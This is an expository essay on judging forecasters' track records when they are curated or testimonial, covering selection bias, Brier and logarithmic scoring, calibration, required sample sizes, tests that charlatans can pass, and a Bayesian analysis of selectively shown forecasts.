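# Judging a forecaster's track record when the published record is curated or testimonial

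## What a forecasting record is and how it gets selected

A forecaster's track record consists of the forecasts he has made and their outcomes. People consult such records when they choose an investment manager or a political analyst, and lately when they decide whose predicted dates for advanced AI to take seriously. Often they see only the part of the record that the forecaster or an admirer picked out, or only hear from someone that the record is excellent.

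In a well-known story, retold in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *How Not to Be Wrong*, a stockbroker sends a stranger ten free predictions about the market, one after another. All ten come true, and the broker then asks for money for the eleventh. The stranger should not pay, because the broker has been sending every possible combination of predictions to tens of thousands of people, and the stranger is one of the few whose ten were all correct. In *Betting On Math*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg looked for evidence that anyone had ever pulled this off and found none. The closest case was a 2008 television programme in which the British magician Derren Brown mailed horse-racing tips to thousands of people and ended up with one who believed Brown had a foolproof system. Ellenberg points out that the trick needs no false statement. The stranger's ten predictions did come true,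 but he doesn't know how many chances the broker had.

A broker who really could forecast would have sent the same ten letters. The stranger can't use them to tell the two brokers apart and has to find out about the letters that went to other people.

### Why a layman turns to track records

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a more general form of the stranger's problem, which he traces to Plato's *Charmides*. A layman who cannot judge a subject has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The layman can listen to their arguments, count how many other experts side with each, ask who has an interest in the answer, or check credentials and track records.

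Most of these are of limited help. The arguments rest on premises that a layman cannot check. He may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but a practised debater can give much the same impression. Credentials amount to agreement with whoever awarded them. Interests are easier to discover, and they matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But often both experts have an interest.

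Goldman thinks track records may be the layman's best source of evidence about experts. An obvious objection is that checking an expert's past answers seems to require the expertise the layman lacks. Goldman replies that laymen may be unable to answer a question at one time but able to answer it later. In 2000, hardly anyone but an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone on the street there will know. So a layman who learns that someone repeatedly answered such questions correctly in advance can infer that she has some way of knowing that he lacks, even if he never finds out what it is.

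A forecaster with a good record might just be lucky. For Goldman, how likely that is depends on the kind of question. A doctor who picks the medicine that works out of tens of thousands has probably not guessed, but a broker who says "up" has roughly an even chance of being right whatever he knows. Many public forecasts are more like the broker's, and getting a handful of those right proves little.

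To draw this inference, the layman has to be able to check that the statement came before the event, that it said what its author now claims it said, and that the event happened. He also needs to know about the failures, because an expert's "success rate", as Goldman calls it, cannot be calculated from the successes alone. Goldman concedes that laymen will only occasionally get the information they need. A juror who hears two rival expert witnesses, for instance, has no opportunity to look up either witness's track record.

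### A forecast that can be judged

This checking is possible only if the forecast has four parts: a dated statement, a probability, a description of the event precise enough that opponents would agree whether it happened, and a named judge. For example, an economist might write on 1 March that there is a 70% chance her country's central bank will cut its main interest rate by 31 December. She would also name a colleague who disagrees with her to judge the forecast in January, using the bank's own announcements.

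The Good Judgment Project, a research programme and forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore ran from 2011 to 2015, required each forecast to have a specific event, a deadline and a probability, and Commoncog's *How Do You Evaluate Your Own Predictions?* explains why. "Tesla is doomed" is a bad forecast because doom might mean bankruptcy or merely defeat by other carmakers, and the forecaster can choose the meaning afterwards. "Tesla will go bankrupt" is clearer but has no deadline, so he can say every year that it just hasn't happened yet. Forecasters need to give a probability because "may" suggests 60% to one listener and 75% to another. If an economist gives a rate cut a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show she is a bad forecaster. Judging her means checking whether the things she calls 70% likely happen about seven times in ten, which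 takes many forecasts and a scoring rule to summarise them.

It matters who judges a forecast because the wording of a question never covers every case. Forecasting platforms write their questions carefully and still have disputes over resolution, the ruling on whether the event happened. Sometimes they have to annul a question. When nobody has named a judge, the forecaster tends to judge his own forecasts.

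### Complete, curated and testimonial records

A *complete record* contains every forecast that someone made under a rule they set before anyone knew the outcomes. The economist would have one if she announced that she would forecast every meeting of the central bank, did so, and left all the forecasts on display. Completeness depends on the rule, not the number of forecasts, so even a list of three hundred can be incomplete.

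In a *curated record*, somebody who already knew the outcomes chose which forecasts to show or how to grade them. A *testimonial record* doesn't list any forecasts and consists only of a claim, made by the forecaster, a client or an admirer, that the forecaster is nearly always right.

The *denominator* is the number of forecasts a forecaster made, including the ones she does not show. Readers can count it in a complete record but have to guess it in a curated one. With testimony, they also have to guess it, and they often cannot tell what the speaker counted as a success.

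### Where selection gets in

Selection can start with the choice of questions, before there are any forecasts to hide. Suppose a commentator predicts every month, at 97%, that a certain stable government will survive the month. He publishes every forecast and is almost always right, but so would be anyone who knew how seldom that government falls. A rival who spends the year on the harder task of forecasting oil prices looks worse. For this reason, Commoncog warns against comparing the scores of people who answered different questions. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang notes that even a top scientist may have a poorer record because they care only about extremely difficult problems. The choice of questions can also be informative. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, observe that the usual scores ignore which questions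 a person chose to forecast, and find that good forecasters tend to take on more questions than bad ones.

The simplest kind of selection happens after the outcomes are known, when someone chooses which forecasts to show. Suppose a newsletter writer makes forty forecasts in a year and gets twenty-two right. In January he sends his subscribers a page headed "Ten calls we got right". The page is accurate, but a subscriber who doesn't remember the other thirty forecasts sees a perfect record. A writer can also select more subtly, from revisions of a single forecast. If he gave a merger a 20% chance in January, 80% in June and 45% in October, and it went through in November, he can quote only the June figure. The Good Judgment Project prevented this by counting every update towards the forecaster's score.

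Even a forecaster who publishes every forecast can skew the record by how he grades it. Suppose a columnist writes, "The coalition will be in serious trouble by spring," and in April one minister resigns but the government carries on. The columnist can mark himself right and a reader who dislikes him can mark him wrong, because the forecast doesn't define "serious trouble". Vague forecasts can also stay open for years. In November 2010 a long list of economists and commentators signed an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, warning that its bond-buying programme risked "currency debasement and inflation". Neither came in the years that followed, but Tetlock complains, according to Commoncog, that the letter set no deadline, so the signatories could always tell people to wait. US inflation did rise sharply in 2021 and 2022, and the letter's wording doesn't settle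 whether that counts.

Finally, selection also affects which forecasters the public hears about. Suppose a hundred columnists each predict a different month for the next stock-market crash. When the crash comes, one of them will have named the right month, and he will get interviews and perhaps a book contract. None of the columnists hid anything, but the newspapers selected the one who was right. A reader can't detect that selection by examining his honest, dated, unambiguous prediction.

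Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that forecasters who become famous for predicting extreme events may be less able than others. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Forecasters who habitually predict unusual outcomes will occasionally get one right and be badly wrong the rest of the time, whereas those who rely on what usually happens will hardly ever predict one. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the well-known experts who had made a big successful prediction against the prevailing view were the worst forecasters over the long term. Three years is a short period for judging long-term accuracy, and the finding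 is about spectacular predictions rather than fame in general. Still, it is a reason to check the other predictions of a forecaster known for predicting a crash.

When a forecaster publishes every forecast and an outside judge grades them, the forecaster can't choose which results to show and loses most of the leeway in grading. The forecaster can still choose easy questions unless someone else sets them. Even a scrupulous forecaster can't correct for the selection that occurs when one columnist out of a hundred gets attention because their forecasts happened to come true.

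### Curation without dishonesty

A record can be as lopsided as the swindling broker's without anyone cheating. Faulty memory explains much of this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Tetlock saw experts on the left and the right construct tidy accounts in which the collapse had been all but inevitable. He came to suspect that they would have done so just as easily whatever had happened. People who misremember their past uncertainty in this way will sincerely report that they saw things coming.

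When a forecast is vague enough to fit several outcomes, the person who wrote it will tend to remember having meant the one that occurred. Editors also select forecasts, because a striking prediction that came true makes an article, while an event that an analyst put at 30% and that did not happen does not. Huang mentions that experts, too, may choose to share their controversial beliefs because the public is less interested in the settled ones. Outsiders then see an unrepresentative sample of what an expert thinks, which could easily make her look worse than she is. Curation is therefore not evidence of bad faith, but it leaves the record incomplete even when no one meant to mislead.

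### What stands behind a claim of accuracy

A reader who cannot examine the forecasts has to rely on other people's accounts of them, and those accounts are only as reliable as the evidence they are based on.

The best backing for a claimed track record is a checkable list held by a third party, such as a tournament organiser or a website that dates each forecast and does not let the author delete it. Such a record relies little on testimony, because the reader has to take the third party's word only that the list is complete and can check the rest.

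The next kind of record is a summary by a client who saw the list of forecasts. Goldman compares the layman to a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses, who can at least ask whether each was at the scene and has good eyesight. A reader can ask similar questions about the client. He saw forecasts firsthand, but perhaps only the ones the forecaster chose to send him, and he may be going by impression rather than a count. He has also paid for the service and may prefer to think the money was well spent. His summary is more useful if it says how many forecasts were logged, so that someone else can ask to see them. "We logged fifty forecasts over two years and thirty-six came out right" does this, while "uncannily accurate" gives a reader nothing to check.

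An anonymous or second-hand report ranks lower because the reader cannot put such questions to anybody. Repeating the report does not make it stronger evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru with blind followers. Another believer adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Blind followers agree either way, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. By the same reasoning, ten articles that copied a success rate from one interview count as one report.

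Followers who do look at the records can also go wrong together. Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate the bias of a coin from their own tosses while seeing everyone's complete and correctly scored record. In one version, they also shifted their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. That made the community less accurate on average than when each worked alone, and a scientist's standing became a much poorer guide to his accuracy. Some scientists had been lucky early, and others copied them. Once opinions had converged, it was hard to distinguish the scientists by their records. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for fifty tosses before trusting anybody. Huang is careful about extending a coin-tossing model to real research, but short records and eager followers, which are all the mechanism requires, are common.

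The forecaster's own word ranks lowest as evidence. He is the only person certain to have had the opportunity to see every forecast, and he would rank near the top if opportunity were all that mattered. But he has the most to gain, and he remembers his record as tidier than it was. His word may be no weaker than a second-hand report, since many of those reports originate with him. If he kept a list of his forecasts, he can provide better evidence by giving it to someone who will check it.

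## How a complete record is scored

Judging a complete record of probability forecasts requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns each stated probability and its outcome into a number.

### Two scores that reward honesty

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. Write q for the probability a forecaster states and x for the outcome, with x equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her Brier score on that question is

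(q − x)²

and the score of her whole record is the average over all its questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Somebody who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. Some researchers add the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", which doubles everything, so that the worst score is 2 and a permanent 50% gets 0.5. A quoted Brier score means little until one knows which version it is.

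The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, and again lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

Both are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and in no other way. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose she believes the event has probability p but states q. With probability p it happens and she scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and she scores q². Her expected score is therefore

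p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on her belief, so her forecast can't change it. The other term is the squared difference between her forecast and her belief, which is zero only when q = p. For the logarithmic score, the expected value −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) is also smallest at q = p.

A hit rate counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a score is proper but not strictly proper, which means that forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs, but one who believes 55% can expect the same score by saying 99%. Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to misreport, even under a good scoring rule. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes the football prediction tournaments that his mathematics department at York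 has run for years. If only the winner gets a prize, those in second and third place before the last few games have a reason to gamble on more definite forecasts than they believe.

The two scores differ most in how they treat a confident miss.

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
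| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast made with 99% confidence only a little more than one made with 90% confidence. The logarithmic score penalizes it twice as much, and it gives a single miss at 100% an infinite penalty, which ruins a record of any length. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets all his money on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

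The two scores also differ on average. A forecaster who says 59% when the right probability is 50% and one who says 99% when it is 90% are both nine percentage points too high, and each loses 0.0081 per question in expected Brier score. In expected logarithmic score, the first loses about 0.016 and the second about 0.144, nearly nine times as much. The logarithmic score therefore suits questions on which the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely matters, though one careless forecast can outweigh the rest of the record.

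With more than two possible answers, the Brier score can give a worse score to the forecaster who put more probability on what happened. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana in an imaginary match. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, while another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gets the worse Brier score because she put all her remaining probability on the draw. The logarithmic score ranks her higher. It is also more closely connected to evidence in general, because the difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores on the same questions is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the actual outcomes were under one forecaster's probabilities than under the other's. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that the logarithmic score is the only scoring rule consistent with judging forecasters by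 likelihoods.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single average hides what a forecaster is good or bad at. The usual first step is a calibration curve, which groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots the fraction of events that happened in each group against that probability. If events the forecaster called 30% likely happened 30% of the time, and the other groups match in the same way, the points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter, since her 90% events happen perhaps 75% of the time and her 10% events 25%.

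The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the curve relates to the Brier score. Suppose group k contains nₖ forecasts, all stating the probability qₖ, and a fraction fₖ of those events happened. Let f be the fraction that happened among all N events. Within one group, the algebra of the honesty proof applies again with the observed frequency in place of the belief, so the average Brier score there is (qₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging over the groups and rearranging the second term gives

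Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is miscalibration, the average squared distance of the curve from the diagonal. The second is discrimination, which is large when events in some groups happened much more often than events in others. It has a minus sign because it improves the score. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on how often the events happened and is outside the forecaster's control.

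Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten questions, and six of the events happen. Forecaster A says 60% every time. Forecaster B says 80% on five questions, of which four happen, and 40% on the other five, of which two happen. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's forecasts form only one group, so his discrimination is zero and he scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The events in B's two groups happened 80% and 40% of the time, each 20 points from the overall 60%, so her discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04 and she scores 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

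Suppose a third forecaster, C, sorts the questions as B does but gives probabilities that are too extreme, 95% for the first five and 20% for the rest.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

C is badly calibrated but still scores better than A. A was well calibrated because he knew that about six in ten questions of this kind resolve yes, but he had no idea which ones would. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show knowledge of the individual questions, and an admirer who reports only that a forecaster is well calibrated has left out how well the forecaster could tell which questions would resolve yes.

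Ten questions are far too few to establish any of this about real people. If events really do happen 80% of the time when B says 80%, exactly four out of five will happen in only 41% of batches of five. Even with twenty forecasts at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's observed frequency could easily be 55% or 85%. Every group needs enough forecasts, not just the record as a whole. A curve with ten points drawn from a hundred forecasts has an average of only ten forecasts per point, so it will look jagged however good the forecaster is.

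### Comparing people who answered different questions

Easy questions improve a Brier score, just as they raise the hit rate of a commentator who keeps predicting that a stable government will survive. In a dry town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day scores 0.09. In a wet town where it rains on half of all days, one who says 50% every day scores 0.25. A score of 0.15 is therefore good in the wet town, but in the dry town it is worse than the forecaster would get by always saying 10%.

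One remedy is to compare each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions, commonly using the skill score, 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score). If the baseline is a constant forecast of 60%, B improves on it by about 17% and A by nothing. The skill score shows whether a forecaster has beaten a simple rule, but MacKay doesn't think it makes different sets of questions comparable. Dividing by a smaller baseline score also enlarges the differences between forecasters, so a 17% improvement in one town isn't equivalent to a 17% improvement in the other. And if the baseline is calculated from how often the predicted events happened, the skill score is no longer proper. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments.

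Tournament organisers often use the crowd as the baseline instead. They subtract the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions, or compare her score with the median participant's. Hard questions worsen everyone's score, so the difference should reflect the forecaster's skill. Gregory Lewis, who has competed on Good Judgment Open, explains in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* why it often reflects other things as well.

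Timing also affects the score. The site scores each question every day and carries a forecast forward until its author changes it. A forecaster who generally beats the crowd therefore earns more credit by answering every question as soon as it opens, so her total partly measures how much time she spends on the site. She can inflate her raw score by waiting until the day before a question closes and then putting 100% on "no" if nothing has happened, which is accurate but takes no forecasting skill.

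A forecaster's score depends partly on which questions they choose, even when everyone is measured against the same crowd. Lewis finds that political questions on the site tend to attract weaker forecasters, many of whom back the side they like, while technical questions attract people who build models. A competent forecaster who sticks to politics can therefore outscore a better one who takes on technical questions. This usefully draws good forecasters to questions where the crowd is wrong, but it makes the league table harder to interpret.

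If Lewis roughly agrees with the crowd on a question and says so, his forecast pulls his average margin back towards zero, so he would look better by not answering. Small disagreements also add little to the margin. Suppose the crowd says 2% and the true probability is 8%. A forecaster who says 8% will score worse than the crowd 92% of the time, and her expected gain is only 0.0036 per question. If she cares about her margin, she should save her effort for questions where the crowd is further from the true probability.

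A forecaster can also look competent by copying. In MacKay's first tournament, in 2010, he was leading with a few games left and his head of department was second. The head had worked out his probabilities from the bookmakers' odds throughout, so he had beaten most of a mathematics department without doing any football forecasting of his own. His probabilities were still useful, but anyone who hired him for his judgement of football would have been better off reading the odds.

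*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests two ways to keep forecasters from gaining by avoiding hard questions. One is to require everyone to answer every question. The other is to score people as if they had given the crowd's median on the questions they skipped, but this gives no credit to the person who forecasts first, without a crowd to rely on. Lewis offers no general solution and recommends treating the scores as useful indicators rather than targets.

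### How many questions it takes

Suppose that a forecaster claims to get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, on questions where a simple rule gets 60%. How long must her record be before an outsider can tell? He might adopt a standard that someone no better than the rule would meet only 5% of the time, and want an 80% chance that she meets it if her claim is true. The number of questions he needs is roughly

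[(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 142.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. If she claims only 65%, he needs about 580 questions, because halving the gap from 60% roughly quadruples the number needed. If he is comparing two people on separate sets of questions, rather than one person against a known 60%, he needs about 280 questions from each to tell 70% from 60%.

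These figures assume that the questions are independent, but those in published forecasts rarely are. Someone who makes ten forecasts about one election will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on who wins. Forecasts that all follow from one view of the economy are linked in the same way. If 140 questions come in fourteen batches of ten, and the correlation between any two results in a batch is 0.3, they carry about as much information as 140 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 38, independent questions.

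Probabilities contain more information than hits and misses, but a short record of them is still weak evidence of skill. Suppose every event in a series has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 50%, and her rival is always ten points off. Her Brier score is better by 0.01 per question on average, but on any one question the difference is either 0.11 in her favour or 0.09 in his. By the standard used above, it takes about 620 questions to show that she is better.

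In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), the mathematician David Aldous simulated whole tournaments. A hundred questions were too few to reliably show differences in long-term accuracy, because the randomness of the events obscured them. He contrasts this with basketball, where a hundred shots show a player's skill directly, whereas a forecaster's score depends partly on events she can't control. Someone whose probabilities are consistently too high will do very well in a year when many of the events in question happen. Among hundreds of entrants, someone's errors usually happen to be in the right direction, and that person can finish ahead of people whose probabilities were closer to the truth.

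Lewis's own rank ranged from the top 0.1% to significantly below average across different sets of questions on Good Judgment Open. He says he got lucky in his best set, where he was on the right side of the crowd on all dozen questions. On many of them he said about 20% where the crowd said 40%, and none of those events happened. Even if 20% was exactly right, ten independent events of that kind would all fail to happen only about 11% of the time.

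### Whether accuracy lasts

If tournament scores were all luck, a forecaster's score in one half of a record would not predict their score in the other half. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, checked this with data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which a research agency of the US intelligence community ran in 2018 and 2019. In the first season, 326 volunteers each answered about 14 questions of their choice from a set of 188 on geopolitics. In the second, 547 paid online workers each answered about 55 of 398 questions. The questions ran for a couple of months on average, and people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

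The researchers split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and correlated people's accuracy in the two. They measured accuracy in three ways, all of which adjusted for question difficulty. Two also adjusted for timing, because questions get easier as their closing dates approach. The correlations were between 0.36 and 0.40 in the first season and between 0.54 and 0.66 in the second, so accuracy persisted, but only partly. At a correlation of 0.4, someone two standard deviations above average in the first half should on average be 0.8 standard deviations above in the second. The second season's higher correlations may be partly due to longer individual records, but the two seasons also had different kinds of participants.

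Himmelstein and colleagues then asked how quickly a record becomes useful. Before any questions had resolved, the best guide to accuracy was a set of tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. Past performance became a better guide than the tests once about twenty questions had resolved. In the first season, however, the strongest predictor at that stage was the number of forecasts people had made, including revisions. Their estimated accuracy became the better predictor only after about forty questions. With eighty resolved, the best statistical model accounted for 57% of the differences between forecasters on the remaining questions. In the second season, the figure was 35% after eighty questions and 53% after two hundred. The models also included the test results and people's age, gender and education, so these percentages don't reflect past accuracy alone.

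A stricter check evaluated the model on questions that had not been used to fit it. Predictions based on past performance alone correlated with later accuracy at 0.28 to 0.41 in the first season and 0.48 to 0.55 in the second, against about 0.2 for predictions based on the tests alone. The questions were geopolitical, with deadlines months away, and often covered subjects the forecasters had to look up. Himmelstein and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to people forecasting in their own field, but they suspect that past performance would be even more predictive there.

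### Whether an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

So far we have assumed that the forecaster is doing her best. Economists and statisticians have also studied a charlatan who knows nothing about the subject but knows exactly how he will be tested, and chooses his forecasts to pass.

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test of weather forecasters. An expert who knows the true probability of rain each day will always pass it in the long run, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) recount in *On comparison of expert*. A forecaster who stays miscalibrated therefore doesn't know the true probabilities, though a forecaster who doesn't know them can still be calibrated.

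Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which days will be rainy. Where it rains on 60% of days in no particular pattern, a forecaster can be well calibrated by saying 60% every day. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a charlatan can pass a calibration test without even knowing the climate, whatever the weather does. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) reports that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result supposedly could not be true. The paper was circulating in 1991 and was published in 1998.

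The charlatan has to randomise. If his forecasts followed a predictable rule, a hostile "rainmaker" could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise, making the forecasts badly miscalibrated. But if he picks each forecast partly by chance, the rainmaker, who knows the past forecasts but not today's draw, can't do this.

Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the rainmaker. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could work out each day's probability of rain and announce the nearest value on a fixed list. Over enough days he would be close to calibrated, so he has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use. Because the list of forecasts and the number of days are both finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that he also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them. He can use that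 strategy without knowing anything about the weather.

The proof also shows that with N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N. A thousand days are therefore enough for an expected gap of ten percentage points, and eight thousand for five points. Hart's argument shows only that the strategy exists, but others have since constructed such strategies explicitly.

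This result gives the charlatan low miscalibration but not discrimination, so he may do no better than someone who states the average frequency of rain. Hart mentions a later result showing that some procedures can take another person's forecasts and beat their Brier score by the amount of their miscalibration. Someone without expertise can therefore supply calibration if they have access to past outcomes, but they have to get discrimination from someone who knows the subject.

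Like a calibration test, a pass mark for the Brier score can't screen out a forecaster with no skill if it must let every true expert pass. When the events are tosses of a fair coin, even a perfect expert says 50% and scores 0.25, so the pass mark can't be stricter than 0.25. But anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, whatever the outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that the difficulty is general. Suppose that a tester examines only one expert, that the expert may propose any theory about the data, and that the test is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then an ignorant expert can avoid exposure for any given number of periods, no matter which test the tester uses. The reasoning again resembles the rainmaker game. Whatever the true state of the world, the true theory would pass, so there is a way of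 choosing theories at random that will probably pass in every state.

There are exceptions if the tester can ask for more than a daily forecast. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* identifies them as tests that use what the expert says he would predict after data that nobody has yet observed. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) later constructed, in *A nonmanipulable test*, a test that an ignorant expert can't reliably pass and a true expert is unlikely to fail. But a tester can't run such tests on a forecaster who gives only the probability of the next event, and most published forecasts give only that.

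The other solutions drop one of the assumptions. One is to compare the expert with a rival instead of testing him alone. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a fair coin that decides whether it rains, with one forecaster always saying 60% and another always saying 10%. Both are wrong, but the first is much closer. If ten out of twenty days are wet, the outcomes are about 18,000 times more probable on his forecasts than on his rival's. The paper sets three conditions for a fair comparison, including that the experts' names should not matter and that someone with the correct probabilities should not lose decisively. It proves that essentially only a test based on this likelihood ratio meets all three. It also describes an earlier result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein: if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, either a likelihood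 test will identify him or the other's forecasts will be close to his. However, the comparison still produces a winner when neither expert knows anything.

Another way to test an expert is to offer him a contract and see whether he accepts. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each of two experts according to how far his Brier score beats the other's, plus a small fixed sum. An expert who knows the true probabilities expects to gain no matter what his rival forecasts. An uninformed expert declines because he risks a loss against a rival who knows them. This works even with a single event to predict, but only if the uninformed expert judges the offer by its worst case and thinks his rival might be informed. Two uninformed experts who submit identical forecasts would both collect the fixed sum.

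Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead treat expertise as the ability to find things out. They show that if experts merely know more at the outset, any contract that every expert would accept, every charlatan would accept too. If experts can investigate, a simple contract does better. The expert receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs.

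Suppose there are two outcomes and a forecaster has no idea which is more likely. In one of Whitmeyer and Zhang's examples, a pilot study would cut his risk of paying the penalty from a half to three-eighths. With a payment of £350 and a penalty of £800, a charlatan who can't do the study expects to lose £50 and should refuse the contract, while an expert expects to gain £50 before the cost of the study. But a charlatan who is wrongly sure of himself will still sign, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter all charlatans, whatever they believe, without deterring the experts too. Their result also requires an expert who doesn't mind risk and a tester who knows roughly the cost and benefit of investigating.

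Finally, the tester can restrict which theories she has to allow for. Suppose everyone agrees that each event in a series has a probability of either 10% or 90%, in an order that past outcomes don't reveal. An expert who knows each event's probability will average about 0.09, and someone who always says 50% will get 0.25, so a pass mark of 0.15 would separate them over a long series. But if some of the events are actually fair coin tosses, an expert who honestly says so may fail.

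Ordinary records still have value despite these theorems. A columnist with thirty published forecasts isn't using a randomised strategy that needs a thousand days to work, and if his calibration looks good, luck is a more likely explanation than gaming the test. A charlatan also can't use these results to beat an informed rival on the same questions. The theorems do imply that passing a test is weak evidence when the forecaster was the only candidate and someone who knew nothing could have passed. Comparing him with a simple baseline or other forecasters on the same questions is more useful. The theorems all assume that the tester sees every forecast, including the ones the forecaster would rather omit.

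## What selection does to the evidence

When a reader sees ten successful forecasts, he needs to know how probable it was that he would see ten successes. That depends on the forecaster's skill, but also on how someone chose which forecasts to show. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of skill after seeing the record = odds of skill before × P(this record shown, if skilled) ÷ P(this record shown, if unskilled)

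The fraction is a likelihood ratio, and both of its probabilities have to take account of how the record was chosen.

### Ten hits

Suppose every newsletter writer either gets 70% of his yes-or-no forecasts right or does no better than a coin toss. One of them publishes a page of ten forecasts, all correct. If he made only those ten, the probability of such a page is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, for a 70% forecaster and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098, for a coin-flipper. The 70% forecaster is about 29 times as likely to produce it.

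Now suppose he made twenty forecasts and picked ten hits to show. He can produce the same page whenever at least ten of the twenty came true. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time can do this with probability 0.983 and a coin-flipper with probability 0.588, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7.

| Forecasts made | Chance that a 70% forecaster can show ten hits | Chance that a coin-flipper can | Likelihood ratio |
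|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 29 |
| 12 | 0.253 | 0.019 | 13 |
| 15 | 0.722 | 0.151 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.983 | 0.588 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.02 |

Suppose one newsletter writer in ten is right 70% of the time and the rest are right half the time. If a writer publishes ten forecasts, all correct, a reader who knows that they are the writer's complete record should be about 76% confident that the writer is one of the better forecasters. If the reader knows instead that the writer picked ten correct forecasts from a total of twenty, the reader should be only 16% confident, up from 10% before seeing any forecasts.

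The ratio falls because the writer chose the forecasts after he knew the results. If an outsider had drawn ten of the twenty at random and all ten had come true, the ratio would still be 29, even with the other ten left out.

The ratio can favour the coin-flipper if the two kinds of writer select their forecasts differently. Suppose that skilled writers make ten forecasts and publish all of them, while coin-flippers make twenty and publish ten hits if they can. A skilled writer has a 0.028 probability of producing a page of ten hits, and a coin-flipper has a 0.588 probability, which is about 21 times as high.

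### Missing outcomes

Sometimes a reader knows that someone made N forecasts but sees the results of only n of them, of which h were hits. The hit rate for the complete record is h/N if all the missing forecasts failed and (h + N − n)/N if they all succeeded. The true rate lies between these two figures, whatever the reason for the gaps.

A consultant who shows 50 of her 60 forecasts, with 45 hits, therefore has a complete hit rate between 75% and 92%, which is still informative. A writer who shows only ten of his 40 forecasts, all hits, has a complete hit rate between 25% and 100%, a range too wide to be informative. The distance between the limits is the share of forecasts that are missing. A reader who assumes that the missing forecasts did no better than the published ones can lower the upper limit to the published hit rate, h/n, which for the consultant is 90%.

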